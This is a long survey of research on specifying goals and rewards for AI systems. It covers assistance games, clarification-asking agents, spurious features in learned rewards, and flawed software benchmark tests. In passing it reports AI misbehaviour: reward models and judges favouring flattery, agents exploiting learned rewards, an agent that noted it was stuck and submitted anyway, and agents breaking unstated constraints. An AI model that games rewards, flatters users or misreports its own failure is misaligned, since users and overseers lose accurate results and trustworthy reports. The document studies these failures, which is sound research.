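An assistant trained with PPO can easily build a house when it is given the plan. When the plan is hidden, it has to learn to guess the goal and act on the guess at the same time, from a very noisy reward. Part of the reward depends on the person's actions, and even a sensible guess about a block is sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing or breaking blocks tends to lose points, so the assistant learns to do almost nothing. The best version partly avoided this by counting only the assistant's own blocks toward the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since such an assistant might gain by keeping the person from building.

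AssistanceZero separates making predictions from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, which plans by simulating many possible continuations of a game with known rules. AssistanceZero isn't given the goal or the person's next action, so its network learns to predict both, including the probability of each block type in each cell. It then plans with these predictions.

Sixteen people also built a house with different assistants, without being told which was which. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness 3.1, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for a network trained to copy a human assistant. They liked how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones.

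The team presents assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) but did not test the two against each other. The copying network corresponds only to the first stage of RLHF. Raters would have struggled to say whether a single step to the left was more helpful than a step up.

### Where the person and the goals come from

An assistant trained this way depends on its model of the person, and a bad model can make it useless to real people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models. One that only maximised reward completed 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. Assistants trained with such models did worst. The best models combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions by five people, and completed 26% in the same time. This small amount of data was enough for building houses, but people asking for help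 with a letter or a contract behave in far more ways.

The game also needs a prior over goals. An assistant trained only on houses is likely to assign a low probability to a bridge. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) avoids this problem by not inferring the person's goal. Its assistant learns to write only the text that a language model can easily predict, such as routine code, and leaves the important decisions to the person. But a similar approach helped little in Minecraft, where an assistant that acted only when it could confidently predict the person's next move built 2.3% of the house.

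Training also needs a reward for every possible goal θ, which can be hard to provide. In Minecraft, a short program can count the missing blocks, but no such program can score how scenic a picture is, even if the user is willing to answer questions. Keeping the goal uncertain helps to find out which goal the user has, but training still needs a way to score the result against that goal.

In 2025 Laidlaw and colleagues could only outline how to apply the game to language models. The actions would be messages, θ would be a written task description, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the conversation had completed the task. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extended the theory to goals that users state in ordinary language and change during the conversation. It reports that keeping an explicit record of the user's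 likely goals helped in three kinds of task.

### When a question is worth its cost

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) implements an assistance game with language models. Its assistant, REVOIR, generates several interpretations of a request and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It simulates answers to possible questions and estimates how much better it could do with each answer. It asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user.

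Suppose a user writes "Send the report to Sam" and has two colleagues called Sam. The assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the user means one of them. If the right Sam is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, sending the report to the likelier Sam now is worth 0.7. Asking would settle which Sam the user means. If the interruption subtracts 0.1, asking is worth 0.9 and the assistant should ask. If the user is busy and the interruption subtracts 0.4, asking is worth only 0.6 and the assistant should send the report. The assistant could also show the user a draft addressed to the likelier Sam. If having to correct it subtracts 0.1, this is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, more than asking.

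The rule also explains why some uncertainty doesn't matter. An assistant that doesn't know whether a J counts as L-like can build an L, which satisfies the user either way. An assistant that asks questions until it is sure what the user means would waste one here.

In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR had to cook for users with hidden preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. Without examples of other users, it satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly as many as an assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. With examples, it satisfied 56 to 59%, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, which asked about five times as many questions.

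When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini only an ordinary prompt and more reasoning effort, it asked very few clarifying questions, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to work on its answer. REVOIR looks only one question ahead and was tested only with simulated users. Its estimate of success comes from a language model, so it is another proxy.

### When agents ask and when they guess

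Agents without such a rule vary widely. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from tasks that agents could otherwise do, and let them question a simulated user who knew what was missing. The table gives the share of runs in which each model asked a question, and the share of tasks it solved in at least one of three attempts, without and with the chance to ask.

| Model | Tool-use tasks: asked | Solved | Code repair: asked | Solved |
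|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

GPT-5.2 gained the most overall from asking questions, but it often asked needlessly. On the tool-use tasks, Sonnet gained just as much with fewer questions. Models also respond to how the user is described. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124, and the gain in completed steps fell from 26 to 17 percentage points.

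An agent may not be able to see a gap in its instructions until it has begun work, so asking questions only at the start is not enough. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database question refers to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

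Opus solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information. When it had to decide what to ask, it solved 39%, the highest of the four models. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%. No model solved more than 10% of the programming tasks. The GPT models rarely detected that information was missing. Opus often detected it, but in 45% of one class of failures it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

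Newer models have not solved the problem. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 versions, in 20,160 runs. Each task had a complete version and others that lacked the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do.

| What was missing | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
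| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last row shows the necklace problem. An agent that isn't told the goal usually gets stuck, which alerts the user, but one that isn't told a constraint finishes the job and violates the constraint. The zero is a little harsh, since the test counts a violation even if a careful person would not have guessed the rule. Still, the user has little protection, because agents seldom ask about constraints. Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions, but they estimated that full answers would have raised success by 24 percentage points where the goal was missing and by only 3 where constraints were missing.

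Vague information can be worse than missing information. Pu and colleagues noticed that phrases like "the file" often led agents to guess confidently and wrongly, while leaving the detail out completely could prompt them to ask. In Huang and colleagues' tests, missing goals did more harm than ambiguous ones when nobody answered questions. With the estimated answers, the order reversed, with 37% success for missing goals and 32% for ambiguous ones.

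How often an agent asks for clarification depends on both the model and its harness, the software that supplies the model with context and runs its tools. Huang and colleagues ran each model in four harnesses. Agents asked in 27% of underspecified runs with one harness and in about 10% with the others. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), researchers gave several open models a person's plan that did not match the robot's model of the task, and none asked what the person was trying to achieve.

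### Rewards for a whole conversation

Ordinary chatbot training may explain some of the guessing. Raters usually compare single replies, and a reply that answers the request tends to look better than one that asks a question. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this discourages models from asking. One remedy is to score each reply by how well the conversation goes afterwards. *CollabLLM* (2025) does this by having a simulated user continue the conversation from each possible reply, so a question can be rewarded for leading to a better final result.

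Such a reward may not be enough. *SpeakRL* (2025) doubts that rewarding the outcome alone will reliably teach a model when and what to ask, and adds rewards for the questions themselves. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) do the same in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*. They found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. Their training gives one reward for asking when the request is ambiguous, and another based on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed language model assigns to the correct answer.

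Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that identified a hidden gap and −0.1 for each that did not, plus a final reward for the share of gaps it found. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests it had learned something general about noticing gaps.

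Training can make agents ask more and better questions, but the clearest gains come from rewarding questions directly. This does not show that a reward for the whole conversation would have the same effect by itself. A reward for questions is also a proxy. With Trinh and colleagues' numbers, asking raises the expected reward whenever the question has more than a one in four chance of identifying a gap in the instructions, even if the user would rather not be disturbed. Knowing when to ask also remains difficult. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked questions about 86% of vague instructions, but it misjudged whether to ask for about one in six of all instructions, vague and clear.

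### Requests that nobody can fulfil

Sometimes no goal fits the instruction. One of Trinh and colleagues' database questions asks for statistics on schools in northern California but names schools in the south. No answer can satisfy both parts, and the agent should say so.

Other requests sound fine but rest on a false premise. A user may ask a robot to fetch a plate from the kitchen when the plate is in the car. In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite research in which people misremembered an object's location about once in seven attempts. They took instructions for finding objects in scanned buildings and made a second version of each, naming a plausible object that was not in the room. The agent has to find the room, search it, and either identify the object or report that it isn't there.

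Existing agents had no way to report this. When the researchers added the option and trained an agent on examples of thorough searches, the agent tended to give up too early. The examples don't mark when a search is complete, and many different searches are reasonable.

Half of the instructions are impossible, so an agent that always answered "not found" without searching would be right half the time. Su and colleagues therefore give no credit unless the agent reaches the right room and decides correctly. They then multiply the score by the share of the room's objects the agent saw and by how closely the length of its search matches a reference. An agent that decides correctly after seeing half the objects, with a search half as long as the reference, earns a quarter of full credit. The best system scored 6.1 out of 100 on this measure. It used one trained model to find the room and general-purpose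 language and vision models to search it. Two agents that relied on language models throughout scored 1.0 and 1.5.

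## Telling relevant features from irrelevant ones

If a user asks an assistant to send a report to Sam, the assistant can ask which Sam they mean. But few users who provide a picture of a red L would think to mention that the blue blocks in it don't matter. A reward model that learns from examples has to work out which features are irrelevant. Some researchers expect it to learn this from enough data. Others think a person has to specify what matters, in code, a rubric or a sentence.

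### Two features that move together

Suppose a robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a user who wants it kept away from a laptop. In every training example, the laptop is on the user's lap. Let x₁ be the mug's distance from the laptop and x₂ its distance from the user, so that x₁ = x₂ throughout training. The reward is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the robot has to learn the weights. The table compares three choices of weights. Paths A and B come from training, while on paths C and D the laptop is across the room from the user.

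| Weights (w₁, w₂) | A: x = (3, 3) | B: x = (1, 1) | C: x = (3, 1) | D: x = (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

All three rewards predict that the user will prefer A to B with probability 0.88, by the Bradley-Terry formula. A million more comparisons with the laptop on the user's lap would not distinguish between them. Once the laptop moves, the first reward scores C higher, the second scores D higher, and the third scores them equally. Only the first matches what the user wants. Many training methods also penalise the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 for the first two rewards and 0.5 for the third, so they would produce the third, with weights (0.5, 0.5).

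A single comparison between C and D would help a great deal, because the three rewards give probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.5 that the user picks C. More data can therefore teach a reward model what to ignore, but only if some of the comparisons separate the features. If only one in a thousand does, learning will be slow.

### Accurate rewards and bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues tested reward learning with plenty of data on three simulated robot tasks, each with a known true reward. For each task, a program compared pairs of trajectories by that reward and produced 52,326 preferences. The trajectories came from an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in. The team trained a reward model on the preferences, then trained agents on the learned reward and on the true one.

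| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored these bad agents above the good ones, so the reinforcement learning was not at fault. In the reaching task, the agent folded its arm and spun very fast. Speed had been slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and even a small weight on speed produces a large reward when the speed is enormous. No training trajectory had shown such spinning, so the test pairs, which came from the same source, could not reveal the mistake.

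Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. Removing distractor features, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching agent. It did not help with feeding, where the reward model had learned to use a relevant feature wrongly. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so "further back is better" fitted them about as well as "closer is better". The robot learned to move the spoon towards the mouth and then past it, behind the person's head.

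Noisy preferences from simulated users made the agents much worse, often without lowering the reward model's accuracy. The users sometimes chose at random, gave earlier moments less weight, skipped pairs in which both attempts were bad, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Accuracy was a poor predictor of agent performance, and some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out pairs produced worse agents than models with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data.

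Hiding a causal feature from the reward model did even more harm. The feeding agent's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the reward model couldn't observe the food on the spoon, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

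The scratching task is the best evidence that a person has to specify which features matter. The true reward required contact at a new spot each time, without too much force. The reward model received all the necessary measurements, but it failed even with more data, a larger network, no distractors and perfect preferences. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added a feature that recorded whether the robot had just made a successful scratch.

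These experiments used fixed sets of preferences. In Christiano and colleagues' method, people keep comparing clips of the agent's latest behaviour, so they would soon see the spinning arm and reject it. Tien and colleagues explored such methods only briefly, so their results are weaker evidence against collecting preferences as the agent changes.

### Choosing the comparisons that help

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks around the problem. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. If the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success just as well as reaching the goal does. A reward model can then learn to reward standing still anywhere. In another task, the agent must fetch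 a key, and most keys in training are yellow.

The IMPEC method is designed to learn more from a limited number of comparisons. It picks the recorded attempt whose rank would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty, then collects comparisons until it can place that attempt in an ordered list. Equally good attempts share a place in the list, which also yields preferences between attempts that nobody compared directly.

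With the same number of comparisons, IMPEC raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 when the agent had to cross a gap in a row of lava, and from 12.9 to 18.1 in an empty room. The gain was small in the key task, and every method did badly when the agent had to find a particular door. Each average comes from five runs, and the researchers call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong". The difference came mainly from how often the irrelevant feature was mistaken for the goal. Well-chosen comparisons can make this mistake less likely, but they can only use attempts already in the recordings.

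### Masking what the instruction leaves out

People often state what matters in an instruction. "Stay away from the laptop" settles the example with paths C and D, provided that the reward model uses the instruction properly. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier methods simply gave the reward model the instruction as an extra input. The model could still rely on irrelevant details that happened to fit the demonstrations.

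Their robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe each state: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. Masked IRL learns a reward from demonstrations with instructions in three steps:

1. If the instruction is vague, as "stay away" is, a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggests what the user meant. If several readings fit, it returns them all.
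2. A language model marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). The resulting list is the mask.
3. The reward model trains on the demonstrations with the maximum-entropy formula, plus a penalty for reacting to irrelevant numbers.

If s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise added to its number j alone, the penalty is

the sum over all irrelevant j of | r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s) |

In the laptop example, suppose the mask marks the distance from the user as irrelevant, and the noise adds 0.4 to it. The reward with weights (1, 0) doesn't change, so its penalty is 0. The penalty is 0.4 for (0, 1) and 0.2 for (0.5, 0.5). All three rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, but the correct one, (1, 0), has the lowest penalty.

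Penalizing the reward model for depending on numbers marked irrelevant is less simple than setting those numbers to zero, but it allows for language model mistakes. If the mask wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, setting the position to zero makes it impossible to learn to avoid the laptop. With a penalty, the reward model can still learn to use the position if the demonstrations depend on it strongly enough.

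Hwang and colleagues simulated users who could care about five features, such as the distance from the laptop or the angle of the mug. For each feature, a user wanted more, wanted less or didn't care, which gives 242 combinations, excluding the user who cares about nothing. The researchers measured the win rate, which is how often the learned reward picked the truly better of two trajectories. Compared with a baseline that only received the instruction as an input, Masked IRL had a win rate up to 15% higher and needed up to 4.7 times less data. Deletion also beat the baseline when the masks were perfect, but it did badly with masks from a language model, especially as the number of demonstrations grew.

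Another test used vague instructions that left out either the object ("stay close") or the relation ("table"). The suggested readings included the right one 76.4% of the time. Clarifying the instructions also made the masks more accurate. Of the numbers the language model marked relevant, 53% truly were with the vague instructions and 71% with the clarified ones. On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a win rate 21.4% higher than the baseline trained on the vague ones.

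For the real arm, two experts guided the robot by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. Masked IRL again had the highest win rate. The team also used each learned reward to choose the best trajectory from a fixed set and measured how much true reward the choice lost. With masks from a language model, Masked IRL's loss was 44.8% smaller than the baseline's, and with perfect masks it was 59.4% smaller.

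These results show that a sentence can replace many demonstrations. But a win rate is a kind of test accuracy, which was misleading in Tien and colleagues' experiments. A robot choosing from a fixed set also can't come up with something like the spinning arm. The scene had few objects, each with its own labelled numbers, whereas a camera image has no number for the laptop's position that a language model could mark as relevant.

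### Length, lists and flattery

Text has no such list of components either, and the irrelevant features of an answer often correlate with its quality. A thorough answer tends to be longer than a careless one, so a reward model can learn to reward length.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then compared which version reward models, language-model judges and people preferred. The four reward models disagreed with the majority of three human raters 39.4% of the time. The three language-model judges, from 2024 and 2025, preferred flattering answers about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

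The training data explain part of this. When only one of two answers in the reward models' data used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. That is only a slight preference, yet jargon was among the features on which reward models and people disagreed most. Lists produced the least disagreement, at about 15%, because the human raters also liked them. Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on what people want, and a correction that removed all preference for lists would make the reward worse.

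In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for more data. They trained reward models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using readers' votes as preferences. Early in training, a model picked the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was longer, but only 57% of the time when it was shorter. Accuracy then stayed roughly level when the preferred answer was longer and rose slowly when it was shorter. Larger models and more data both reduced the influence of length and formatting.

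This fits the laptop example, since the votes include many cases in which a short answer beat a long one. But the improvement was roughly logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the amount of data by about the same factor. The models also continued to rely on style more than the voters did. On tests of people's subjective preferences, more training data brought no clear improvement, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the raters' preference for longer answers.

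Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite on theoretical grounds in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and assume that the model scores answers by a weighted sum of features. Under that assumption, the model can keep relying on an irrelevant feature even with unlimited data from the same source, if the feature differs on average between preferred and rejected answers or varies together with a feature that matters. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that the relevant factors can be recovered from data without labels for the irrelevant ones. Their proof depends on assumptions about how the data arise, and no method could separate two features that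 always change together, as they do while the laptop is on the user's lap.

### How well corrections hold up

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues' remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in irrelevant features. During training, each answer in the pair wins half the time. If m is the difference between their rewards, the average penalty is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)], where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

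The penalty is smallest when m = 0. In the laptop example, suppose two paths both stay at a distance of 2 from the laptop but pass the user at distances of 1 and 3. The weights (1, 0) give the paths equal rewards and a penalty of 0.69. The penalty rises to 0.81 for (0.5, 0.5) and 1.13 for (0, 1), so the tie favours the correct weights, (1, 0).

Training on a tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore choose the ties on which the current model's scores differ most, or estimate each tie's effect directly. Both methods achieved about the same reduction as random selection, with fewer ties. Ties are additional data, and creating them requires someone who knows which features are irrelevant, or can at least recognise that two answers are equally good. The discussion under *Tie training can make DPO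 RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the work, acknowledges this limit. If the best available judgement is only that two answers look equally good after careful study, ties can remove only the faults that a careful reader would notice.

Other corrections have had mixed results. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer is marked as worse. This lowered the models' disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

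Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that some attempts to correct reward models' bias towards long answers had gone too far. They gave five reward models wrong answers to school mathematics problems alongside right answers in short and long versions. An older model scored the long ones higher. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove this bias, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

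To correct the length bias, the team averaged the network's internal activity over long answers and over short ones, took the difference as the "length" direction, and removed that component before the network computed its reward. This reduced bias toward either long or short answers and lowered accuracy on a general test by less than one percentage point. The same technique reduced a bias against answers that admit uncertainty.

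Removing a single direction did not fix reward models' preference for flattery. Fein and colleagues tested five models on questions they could otherwise get right. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24 to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. An answer's length can change without affecting its correctness, but whether agreeing with a user is good depends on whether the user is right, so no single direction captures the fault.

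Correcting for one irrelevant feature can also push a model toward another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token from its reward. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when the team trained without the penalty. This is probably because dropping words of doubt shortens an answer, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher.

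Lamparth and colleagues prove that a fixed set of test answers cannot show whether a correction to the reward removed a bias, moved it to another feature, or overcorrected it. All three can get identical scores, even when the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set. The outcome depends on which answers the model produces after training, which depends on the model that training started from. They recommend training a model on the corrected reward, or at least using the reward to select among a model's answers, and then measuring length, confidence and flattery in the results. None of the 30 published works on corrections that they surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias rather than moved it.

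### Robots that don't need the instruction

A model can learn to ignore the instruction it is given. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied robot policies that receive camera images and an instruction and produce movements. These policies learn by copying demonstrations, without a reward, but correlated features mislead them in the same way. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.1% of the time with the instruction and 69.1% without it. π₀.₅ succeeded 96.9% of the time with the instruction and 51.7% without it.

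The policies can succeed without the instruction because most scenes in LIBERO come with a single task, so the picture is enough to identify it. In one part of the benchmark, the tasks share the same scene and only the instruction differs. Success without the instruction fell to about 10% for both policies on that part. High scores on the other parts are therefore poor evidence that a policy understands language.

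Fang and colleagues also gave the policies new but feasible instructions in the familiar scenes. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task 0.4% of the time and the old one 78.6% of the time, while π₀.₅ completed them 13.2% and 60.9% of the time. In one group of tasks, removing the object used in the old task raised three policies' average success on the new instructions from 20% to 40%. The policies had some ability to do the new tasks, but the presence of the familiar object led them to repeat the old one.

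One remedy, which needs no new demonstrations of the task, computes the robot's movement with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference. The best version, which uses a separately trained policy that sees only images, raised π₀.₅'s success rate on new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7%. Demonstrations of other tasks in the same scene also help. In a real-robot experiment, the researchers trained π₀.₅ on 20 demonstrations of each scene's usual task and tested it on four less usual ones. It succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with no demonstrations of these tasks, 8 with one demonstration of each, and 22 with two. Some of this gain may come from practice at the movements, but the extra demonstrations also meant that π₀.₅ needed the instruction to tell the tasks apart.

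## Rewarding every valid solution

Even when an instruction is clear and no irrelevant feature affects the reward, the person who designs the check may have pictured only one of many valid results, such as one of the 96 Ls that fit on the board.

People often build a check from a single result they know to be correct, because they already have it. Such a check rejects the other valid results, and loosening it usually lets in some invalid ones. Most of the recent evidence on both errors comes from software, because software tests are usually based on one programmer's solution.

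### One fix among many

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, users report faults as "issues". A developer who fixes one submits a patch, usually with tests. Researchers turn these records into tasks by giving an agent the issue and the old code, hiding the tests, and rewarding any patch that passes them. Before accepting a task, they typically check only that the old code fails the tests and the developer's own patch passes. This doesn't show that other correct fixes can earn the reward.

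*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a test that can reject valid solutions. An issue asks the developers of pandas, a data library, to warn users that a function will stop accepting a certain kind of input. The issue doesn't specify the warning's wording, but the hidden test requires the original developer's exact sentence. In one group of eight training attempts, every attempt added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, while four failed only the test that checks the wording.

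Suppose those four were valid fixes and the last two were not. (Over several groups, 11 of 15 such attempts passed once the researchers removed the wording requirement.) GRPO, which compares each reward with the group's average, then gives these advantages:

| Attempts | Actual reward | Advantage | Correct reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 valid, with the developer's wording | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +0.58 |
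| 4 valid, with other wording | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 faulty | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.73 |

Training pushes the model away from the four valid fixes exactly as hard as from the two faulty ones. It also rewards the developer's wording three times as strongly as it should. Zhang and colleagues used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which changes the sizes of the advantages but not their signs.

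A test that rejects every reasonable attempt does less damage, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. In another task, the user asks for one function to return its results in pages, but a test fails unless a second function, not mentioned in the issue, does the same. Of 40 attempts in five groups, 30 did what the user asked and got no reward. Only one attempt also changed the second function, and it was the only one rewarded. The model learned nothing from four of the groups, and from the fifth it learned to do more than the user had asked.

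### The cliff and the ladder

Instructions can also describe only some of the acceptable solutions. *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023) studied agents that earn extra reward for following written instructions in Montezuma's Revenge. The instructions covered three rooms and came from game forums. The baseline agent had no instructions but received a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

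One experiment compared simulated rewards that followed exact rules with a trained network that matched play to instructions. The learning score below is higher when an agent succeeds earlier and more often during training.

| Reward added to the baseline | Learning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Full matches only | 0.608 | 100% |
| Partial matches too, in the right order | 0.183 | 73.3% |
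| Partial matches too, in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| Trained network | 0.069 | 16.7% |

The last three agents learned significantly more slowly than the baseline because they earned reward for play that only partly matched the instructions. When order didn't matter, the agent kept trying to follow the final instruction, which was to walk to the door, without having fetched the key.

Huang and colleagues also argue that even a perfect matching reward can slow an agent down in a difficult room. In one room, the instructions are to climb down a ladder, but the baseline agent learned to jump straight from the cliff. Both routes are acceptable, but only the ladder earns the extra reward. If the instructions leave out most of the good routes, the agent has fewer ways to earn that reward.

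This explanation is plausible, but the averages don't show the slowdown, because the agent with the perfect reward scored slightly higher than the baseline. The evidence for it is a map of where the agents went. Instructions also clearly helped an agent without the curiosity bonus, which failed in all three rooms without them. An agent that explores badly may gain more from being shown one route than it loses from ignoring the others.

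### Narrow tests and wide tests

The best-known audit of tests that reject valid work concerns SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from GitHub issues in Python projects. OpenAI created it from an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench, whose tests it already distrusted. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three checking each one. In 61.1% of the tasks, at least one of the three objected that the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded every task with a serious objection and chose the 500 from the rest.

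This was not enough. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. They found material flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks:

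- 35.5% had narrow tests, which require particular details of the implementation and so reject other solutions that work;
- 18.8% had wide tests, which check for functions that the description never requested;
- 5.1% had other flaws.

The word "wide" is a little misleading, because a wide test isn't lenient. It rejects valid solutions just as a narrow one does.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has a narrow test. The issue asks for diagrams to show the types that programmers have declared in their code. The tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the original developer wrote but the issue never mentions. A solution that does the same work under another name crashes when the tests start, before they check any diagrams.

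The wide test comes from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The original patch fixed three issues with a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p, but the task describes only one of them, that the function misses the solution x = 0. Models often fixed this issue but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% is a share of those tasks. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. Passing could be misleading too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning recalled release notes that mention the unstated requirement.

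This audit examined an evaluation, so it is only indirect evidence about rewards used in training. Bad tests in an evaluation can give a finished model the wrong score, but they don't change the model.

### Audits of the successor

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that automated investigation with human review found faults in 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, and a separate review by engineers found faults in 34.1%. OpenAI now calls narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts". The new name for wide tests suggests another remedy, adding the missing requirement to the description instead of removing the test.

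Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They count a task as valid only if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, although many of the repairs fixed technical problems with the grading software. In 141 tasks, the main fault was a test requirement that the instruction did not state. They corrected 119 of these, usually with a short addition. They discarded the other 22, for example when a test checked how the developer had written the code and stating that requirement would have given away the solution. To check a rewritten instruction, they had an engineer who had never seen the original task solve it from the new text alone.

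Tests can also accept incorrect solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 random tasks from the benchmark's original version, found that lenient tests were the most common fault. One task asks that people be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply one. The older SWE-bench Verified has the same problem. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stronger tests to it and rejected 19.78% of 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, which moved the leading agent down to fifth place.

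### The same kind of tests as a training reward

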